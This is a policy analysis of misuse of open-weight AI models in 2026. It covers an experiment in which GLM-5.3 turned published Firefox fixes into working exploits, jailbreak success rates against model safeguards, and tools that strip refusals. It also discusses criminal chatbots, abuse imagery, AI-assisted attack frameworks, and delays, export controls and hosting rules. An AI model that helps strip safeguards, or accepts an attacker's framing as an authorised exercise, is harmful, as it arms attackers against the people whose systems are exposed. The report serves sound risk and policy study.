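#### From security fix to attack

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, worked with colleagues at Epoch AI to test usefulness directly by giving Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a task that an attacker might set. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, publishes code fixes before it sends them to users. During that delay, known as the patch gap, anyone can study a fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

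For each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaw from the published fix, found ways around the browser's other protections and built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on preparation such as building a realistic test environment. The first group to do this would therefore pay far more than $1,000, but could then attack each new version cheaply. The researchers produced no working attack on Google's Chrome with a similar budget. GLM-5.3 also needed a second flaw, not yet public, to attack the most recent Firefox versions. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make further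 attacks of this kind harder.

This was a test using GLM-5.3 without fine-tuning, and the team reported no criminal use. The team described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work. In separate simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A hacker who can do that has little reason to look for a copy with the safeguards removed, so a count of modified models would miss this kind of misuse.

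### Recorded harm, by domain

The evidence of actual misuse differs greatly from one domain to another.

| Domain | Open models? | Modified? | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery | Yes, the most common tool | Yes | Unknown, but the pattern was clear by 2024 |
| Cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | In some attacks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Criminal chatbots | Often | Often | Often one or more generations old |
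| Terrorism | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Sexual abuse imagery

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. In his talk, Casper quotes the foundation's explanation that offenders can run the models offline on their own devices, where almost nobody can check what they produce.

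People have modified open image generators for this purpose, and the harm is widespread. The tallies of stripped models above exclude these generators because they cover only text models. Image generators usually have far fewer parameters than large language models, so people could modify and run them at home before that became practical for strong text models.

This case is poor evidence about the pace of recent releases because the IWF findings that Casper and colleagues cite date from 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 began the current rush of strong open text models. The findings do show that a developer cannot assume its model is safe to modify just because nobody has used it to cause a catastrophe. Many smaller crimes can together do great harm, even if none stands out.

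#### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a language model plan an attack, run hacking tools and learn from what fails. They paired these with cheap open models or with commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers.

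The agency saw the Artex framework most often. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Specialists originally wrote such programs to test their own organisations' defences.

The NCSC's account shows that open models play a part in some attacks, but it does not give the share of attacks that involve them, name the models or mention fine-tuning. Attackers may not need fine-tuning, since K3 and GLM-5.2 both attempted hacking tasks in tests without anyone removing their safeguards. In a framework designed for security testing, a model may also treat a criminal's instructions as part of an authorised exercise, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox task.

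The agency added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The tools mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. A large increase in the number of attacks is also a marginal risk, even though a supporter of the marginal-risk view could cite these findings as evidence that open models have added little so far. If an attacker can try 1,000 organisations instead of 50, and 2% of them have left an old flaw open, the number of victims rises from 1 to 20 without any new technique.

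#### Criminal chatbots

A criminal can put a model stripped of its safeguards behind an ordinary chat window and sell access to it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that cybercriminals increasingly build services this way. Customers don't need to know which model they are using or how it was modified.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing website GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve harmless purposes as well. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The applications also included 257 security tools, 9 programs dedicated to generating malware and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot. Another 110 applications mentioned Telegram, a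 messaging service through which people without technical skill can use a model.

These figures cover available software and do not count victims. Many of the applications may have almost no users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, or an average of seven each. Two hacking chatbots by the same programmer had 201 and 25 stars.

Both of those chatbots ran on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, a stripped version of a model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023. A single developer created the Dolphin family, which powered 30% of all the applications. Criminal chatbots are therefore good evidence that people build on open and modified models, but little evidence that they want the newest ones.

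Some companies legally sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin model from the creator of that model family and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. Its customers include ordinary users who dislike refusals, so sales can't be used to measure crime. Such services were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

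#### Terrorism

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals are evidence that terrorists use AI, but they don't show how many of the tools ran on open models, whether anyone had modified the models, or whether the attacks would have happened without AI.

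Some scholars of terrorism argue that AI will make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because they usually choose tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that description. It needs no account, and no company can monitor it or cut it off. If both arguments are right, a terrorist would benefit from a stripped model but might not need a large or recent one.

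Court cases also cover only people whom prosecutors charged, for acts committed months or years earlier. A terrorist who started using a model released in summer 2026 would probably not appear in court records yet.

### Whether misuse follows new releases

People who strip models move quickly to new ones. Alibaba released its first Qwen3 models in April 2025, and by 9 September Sokhansanj had counted 429 stripped versions. The Chinese share of new stripped models and related repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in spring 2025, mostly because of Qwen. Sokhansanj also sees jumps in the number of stripped models after major releases, but he compared the dates by eye and misdates Qwen2, a 2024 model, to mid-2023.

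The largest documented jump followed the release of a tool. Heretic, which appeared in November 2025, can remove a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new stripped models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for roughly 54% of the later output:

338 × 0.54 ≈ 183 models a month with Heretic, and 338 − 183 = 155 without it.

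Heretic can account for about three quarters of the increase. Output from other methods also rose, from 89 to 155 a month, and new base models may have contributed to that rise.

#### Old models that suffice

Developers created about 30 applications a month with stripped models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared, as it became easier to get models through Ollama, a program that installs and runs a model with one command. Ollama's library offers Dolphin by default, which helps explain why so many applications use Dolphin. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

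A builder who chooses the easiest model to install may keep using it for years. Someone can also make up for an old model's weaknesses with a newer one that still has its safeguards. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which researchers had a model stripped of its safeguards write basic malware, which a stronger, safeguarded model would refuse to do, and then used the stronger model to turn the malware into ransomware.

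A count of applications may still understate the use of new models because it covers only public code, and a professional group that attacks companies is unlikely to publish its tools on GitHub. Such a group also has more reason to pay for the strongest model.

#### The cyber timeline

Nine days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (25 June 2026) reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking. Jailbreaking uses prompts to get past a model's refusals and leaves its weights unchanged. The discussions show interest in the model, but they are not records of attacks.

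If new releases caused the attacks of autumn 2026, the order of events should at least be consistent with that.

| Date in 2026 | Open-weight releases | Reports about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | |
| 25 June | | Forum users discuss jailbreaking GLM-5.2 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | |
| 22 September | | Record numbers of security fixes, but no comparable rise in attacks |
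| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | |
| 3 November | | Still no rise in exploitation to match the flaws found |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| 24 November | | NCSC reports a marked rise since September |

The reports of 22 September and 3 November come from Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). They seem to conflict with the NCSC's later statement that attacks had been rising since September. This may be because the reports compared attacks with the enormous number of flaws that companies were finding, while the NCSC's statement concerned attacks that used AI. Victims may also have reported incidents late.

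The rise began two months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so that model cannot have started it. GLM-5.3 fits the dates better, and it was cheap, good at hacking and had weak safeguards. But the NCSC also mentions resold access to commercial models, and the frameworks may have spread at the same time, so the timeline isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

Comparing the dates of attacks and model releases is almost useless when releases are frequent, because almost any rise in attacks will appear to follow a new model, whether or not that model contributed to it. Three Chinese developers alone have published a strong model about every 28 days. If their releases were evenly spaced, a rise in attacks that began on a random day would come two weeks after the latest release on average, and never more than four weeks after.

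Recording which model each attacker used, and how old it was at the time, would provide better evidence. If releases drive misuse, the share of attacks that use a new model should jump soon after its weights come out. The jump should be largest for models that can do something earlier ones could not.

The difference in ability between new and old models probably matters more than the number of releases. An old model can already write a convincing fraudulent email, so another release changes little for a fraudster. According to Ament and colleagues, attacks through the patch gap used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. An open model that could do the work was a real change for attackers without those resources.

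### Why attribution is hard

Someone who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on their own computer leaves no account, payment or chat history with an AI company. Investigators usually see only the result, such as a fraudulent message or traces of a break-in, and many models could have produced it. A seized computer may contain the model, but police have to find and arrest the suspect first.

Investigators who have the model file may still be unable to tell where it came from, because people rename models, compress them and merge several into one. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of its repositories, and 21% of the original stripped models carried no information about how their makers had removed the refusals. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by mapping how models are related, such as which ones people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others. Casper and colleagues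 want better tools for this, along with watermarks that would identify individual copies of a model. Investigators could use a map or watermark to trace a file they have, but would need other evidence to connect it to a crime.

Attack frameworks also make it harder to trace misuse to a particular model, because an attacker can often switch models without changing the rest of the software. An investigator may recognise Artex on a network, for example, and still not know which model it used.

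The public record also undercounts misuse of open models more than misuse of closed ones, because a closed developer can spot misuse in its own logs and publish the case, whereas nobody keeps central logs for an open model. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with each type of model. If investigators identify the model in 40 of the closed-model attacks but only 5 of the open-model ones, the public record will show eight times as many attacks with closed models.

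The record of attacks with modified open models is incomplete, so a low count is only weak evidence that few took place. Critics also can't assume from an incomplete record that such attacks are common. A rise in attacks that use AI is not evidence against open models in particular unless someone can show which models the attackers used.

### What defenders gain

GLM-5.3 could be useful to defenders as well as attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find software flaws, and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws. The Firefox experiment also led Mozilla to fix an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had exploited.

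Refusals can hinder defenders, because security teams need to imitate attacks to test their systems and a model may refuse requests that look criminal. Some of the security tools that 10a Labs found may be used for such testing, which is one reason it classed most applications as ambiguous.

The largest repair efforts have relied on closed models or on a mix of open and closed models in proportions that nobody has reported. Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Major companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers fixed more than 1,000 in October 2026. Martin reports that British officials attribute this speed to AI, but not to open models specifically.

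More repairs also give attackers more published fixes to study. If a fix is published seven days before the next update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it reveals, users remain vulnerable for at least five days. Shipping the update within two days would protect everyone who installs it promptly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but that may not be fast enough.

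Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. A criminal loses little if an agent makes a mistake on someone else's network, but a company that lets an agent change its own systems could shut down its business.

Defenders have some advantages that don't depend on having the better model. Current attack frameworks try so many things that they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. The NCSC also says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Removing forgotten passwords and keys and installing updates promptly makes an organisation harder to attack, whether the attacker uses a new model or an old one.

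## Who can delay a release or set conditions on it

Only the developer can reliably delay the release of a model's weights. Governments can require tests or block releases by companies under their authority, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American and European regulators have little practical power. After a release, websites and hosting companies can make a model harder to get or use, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

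### What a delay achieves when rivals keep publishing

Suppose a developer has finished an open-weight model that is better at hacking than any other, and a rival will publish an equally good one in three weeks. If the developer waits six weeks, the delay keeps the ability from the public for only the first three. During the last three, the developer loses users to the rival without keeping the ability from anyone. In general, a delay keeps an ability from the public until the delay ends or a comparable model appears, whichever comes first.

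A developer rarely knows when that model will appear. In the second half of 2026, the leading open model changed about every 47 days. If comparable models arrive at random at that average rate, a delay of D days keeps the ability out of circulation for an average of

47 × (1 − e^(−D/47)) days.

A six-week delay then gains 28 days, and a twelve-week delay gains only 11 more. The gain is larger if the next leading model lacks the dangerous ability, for example because its developer filtered the training data.

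Delaying a model's release does not keep its capabilities from the public if an equally capable open model is already available. Delay therefore matters most for the strongest open model in a dangerous subject, which may not be the strongest model overall.

Even a short delay can have a lasting benefit if people use it to repair software. Suppose the developer has privately reported the flaws its model found, patches exist, and owners install them on 5% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day. After three weeks,

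1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

of the machines are safe, and they stay safe when the rival publishes. If the developer tells nobody about the flaws, the same three weeks may protect no one.

Delay also works better when rivals wait too. The table extends the example to a rival that might agree to the same six weeks.

| Who waits six weeks | When the ability becomes public | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
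| Nobody | Day 0 | 3 weeks ahead |
| Only the developer | Day 21 | 3 weeks behind |
| Both companies | Day 42 | 3 weeks ahead |

With an agreement, the delay lasts twice as long and the developer keeps its lead. But the rival could gain three weeks alone in the market by breaking its promise and publishing on day 21. A third company that never joined could also publish early, so the agreement works only as long as no capable outsider publishes.

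Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back products may face antitrust claims. A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create an exemption allowing companies to share information about security risks and, after giving written notice, jointly delay or limit high-risk models (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Participation would be voluntary, and the Attorney General could go to court to stop companies from abusing the exemption. The sponsors also present the bill as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models, which makes it an unlikely basis for an agreement with Moonshot or Z.ai.

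Three state legislators propose that leading companies agree to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent inspectors verifying compliance (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Verification would discourage cheating, but the agreement would not bind companies that don't join.

### What governments can require

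Governments could make competing developers delay their releases without relying on the developers' promises. Government measures differ in how far they apply outside the country or bloc that adopts them.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Effect on weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | In force | Nobody, since review is voluntary | None through the review |
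| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills | Not law | Developers of frontier models | Hard to enforce against a foreign developer |
| EU AI Act | In force | Companies that put models on the EU market | Covers them, but cannot recall copies |
| China's export catalogue | Revision in draft | Exporters of Chinese technology | Could stop Chinese releases at the source |
| US export controls | In force, with new rules expected | Exporters of American technology | Almost none |
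| US procurement limits | Vary by agency and state | Public bodies and their suppliers | Can keep the models out of government systems |

#### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing models.

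Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it. According to PBS, he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the June order as a scaled-back version. PBS also reported that the June order's 30-day limit was shorter than some in the industry expected. That limit is still longer than the rival takes in the example above.

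On 4 August, leading companies agreed to a framework for carrying out the order. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but it appears to cover only closed models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. This leaves out the releases that worry US officials most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are also left out.

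Although the review is voluntary, the government can influence when a closed model comes out. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI could widen access in steps because it hosted the model. For an open-weight model, the government would have to make its request before the files went online.

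The order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse could help against foreign models too, because attackers can't exploit a patched flaw whether they use an American model or a Chinese one.

#### The bills before Congress

Three bills would replace voluntary review with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

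Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to carry out the checks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

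For open weights, the most valuable provisions apply before release. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the leading open model kept changing every 47 days, it would change 11 times in that period.

Any of these laws could stop an American company from publishing weights. The United States could threaten the American business of a company in Beijing or put pressure on American websites that host its files, but it could not stop the company from publishing on a Chinese website.

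A fourth proposal, the Great American AI Act, relies more on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the act's duties closely follow existing state laws. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Frontier developers would also have to report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. Since a company could publish the report and the weights together, this would inform users without giving outsiders time to check the model before release.

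#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's guidelines treat offering a model for public download as one way of doing this. A Chinese developer that posts weights for Europeans to download can therefore have duties under the Act.

The basic duties are to document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two.

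The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to publish. The Commission can fine companies and order them to withdraw a model, though this would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

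Some recent licences may also be too restrictive for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines require a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely, without limits based on the user's size. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't meet this requirement, because larger hosting companies must negotiate an agreement. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would meet it, though the exemption would not apply if the model posed systemic risk.

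The Act can also impose duties on people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The modifier's duties cover only the changes.

Removing refusals takes far less. A common estimate for training is six calculations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning all 2.8 trillion weights of a model as large as K3 on 100 million tokens would therefore take at most about

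6 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 10⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ calculations.

That is about one two-thousandth of the threshold, even with a generous amount of data. The rule would cover a company that makes a major upgrade. For example, Moonshot nearly doubled the total computation when it trained the K2 base further to make K2.5, so an outsider who had done the same would have exceeded the threshold. But most people who remove safeguards aren't covered, because the rule is based on the amount of training rather than the danger of the change.

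#### China's draft export controls

Only China's government could stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

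The draft would restrict other technologies, which usually means exporters need permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access to it.

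Publishing weights is more like transferring a model than providing access to it, because recipients get the model itself. If the final catalogue treats a free public download as an export, Chinese developers may need a licence before they publish weights that contain restricted technology. If it exempts openly available technology, most of the releases described so far could continue as before. How the catalogue treats open-source technology could therefore matter more to the rest of the world than anything else in it.

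The proposal did not stop the releases of autumn 2026. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash a day after the draft appeared, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights during the public comment period, which ran until 15 November according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The article also quotes a consultant who says that a control is usually not a ban.

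The draft's stated purpose is to protect national security and keep core technology in China. A licensing office with those aims might approve a model that helps amateur hackers and reject a harmless one with a valuable design. China's guidance on misuse is less strict. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites TC260, a national standards committee, which recommends that open-source developers and their communities agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibited uses.

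#### American export controls and procurement

An American export rule from January 2025 required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but *The open weight paradox* notes that it exempted any model whose weights were already public. A company therefore needed a licence to send such a model to one foreign customer, but not to publish the weights for the whole world. The government withdrew the rule later that year, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, expects a replacement.

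The Commerce Department can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 required a licence (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

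Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves, according to Lawfare. Z.ai published the weights three days later. No equivalent order could have switched off the copies people then downloaded.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell or send to the company, including advanced chips. The listing can make training more expensive, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the finished model.

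Procurement rules limit what public bodies use rather than what developers release. Texas and New York, for example, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Agencies could also reward safety review by buying only models whose developers have published worst-case tests. This rule would apply equally to American and foreign models, and a developer could meet it without asking permission to release its model.

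Procurement limits are easier to impose before a product spreads. A joint report by the House committees on Homeland Security and the Chinese Communist Party compares Chinese AI models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress warned about in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees consider models harder to replace, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. A supplier may not know that its software contains a model its government customer has banned. Procurement limits also have no effect on criminals, because they don't sell to the government.

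### Controls after publication

Four kinds of control remain once the weights are public, and they work best against people who are easy to identify or who make little effort to get around them.

#### Model-hosting sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, label copies stripped of their safeguards, or require users to register. A few accounts supply most downloads of stripped models, so a site could quickly remove much of the visible supply, but the files would remain on other sites and private machines. Alibaba's ModelScope also distributes open models, so an American order to Hugging Face would not be enough to make a Chinese model unavailable.

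Deleting a model from a hosting site matters most for casual users and for small models, which people can run without another company's help once they have downloaded them. Deleting every model labeled "uncensored" would also remove tools for fiction and security testing, and would encourage uploaders to use a different label.

#### Companies that run models for others

For very large models, the company that hosts the model is a more useful point of control. Kimi K3 needs at least eight expensive data-centre chips, so most users depend on a host. The host can check requests, identify its customers and cut off accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

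Even if most hosts block requests to attack a network, an attacker can take the same requests to one that doesn't. In the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, the companies hosting the model blocked none of the work. An attacker can also rent chips and load the weights privately. The cloud company then sees how much computing the customer uses, but not necessarily what the model does.

Rules on hosts also become less effective as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. A rule might work while an ability requires a rack of chips, then fail once a laptop is enough. Until then, it could still give defenders time, possibly more than a developer's delay would.

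#### Licences

A licence can prohibit criminal uses or require a host to keep safety filters. GLM-5.3's licence requires very large companies to undergo a security review. A developer can cancel a contract with a host that ignores such terms.

New licence terms generally don't apply to weights already released, though. Z.ai gave everyone broad rights to GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so the stricter licence for GLM-5.3 doesn't restrict the earlier weights. Developers also write licences partly for commercial reasons. The House committees interpret recent requirements that large users negotiate separate agreements as a sign that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they once gave away. Charging hosts doesn't improve safety unless the agreement also requires safeguards.

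#### Tracing copies

Investigators can often identify a modified model by comparing its weights with those of known models. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so most of them still closely match the original's. The match weakens after heavy retraining or merging, and there is no match when someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Comparison also requires access to the modified model's weights, which a hosted service normally keeps private.

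Where tracing works, it can help a company find out whether its products contain a model with a known fault, and it can improve the record of misuse. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model against several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. This attribution is more specific than British officials gave for the attacks they described that autumn, but it doesn't establish that anyone had modified the model or that the attacks could not have worked with an older one.

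Labels that developers build into a model are less reliable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that fine-tuning or direct editing can remove the marks that identify a model's output as AI-generated. People who want to hide would strip the marks, so only the output of cooperative users would still carry them.

### The case against tighter controls

Opponents argue that controls on release would concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to comply. If a review costs $1 million, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 20% to that of a $5 million one. A threshold can exempt small projects, and both the American bills and the EU's strictest duties focus on the most powerful models. But a new company competing at that level would still have to pay this cost before it had much revenue.

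Secret rules make this worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) observes that the big companies have read the unpublished American framework, while most open-source developers have not. Being exempt doesn't fully protect these developers either, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has approved, as some told Nolan. These are strong objections to secrecy and to favouring particular companies, but weaker ones to a public rule that requires the same tests from every developer of a sufficiently capable model.

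Controls can also keep researchers from getting the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that outsiders need the weights to check developers' claims independently, and that testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they use the same files and tools. Early access for vetted researchers would only partly solve this, because a critic of the company might not qualify.

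Another objection is that national controls mostly move users elsewhere. Senators argued in a letter published in August that unpredictable American oversight of closed models gives customers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight ones (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any American ban on Chinese models. It cites an investor's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and argues that a ban would hurt those companies without limiting what any model can do. Just Security similarly expects open models to get past export controls, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

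This objection is convincing for bans based on a model's country of origin, because K3 would be no less useful to a criminal if an American company stopped using it. It is less convincing for tests before release, because a review can also help find and repair flaws that foreign models would otherwise exploit. Another article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time even when they cannot decide which country leads in AI. The value of that time depends on what defenders do with it, and a government that delays a model without helping anyone prepare takes on the drawbacks of control for little benefit.
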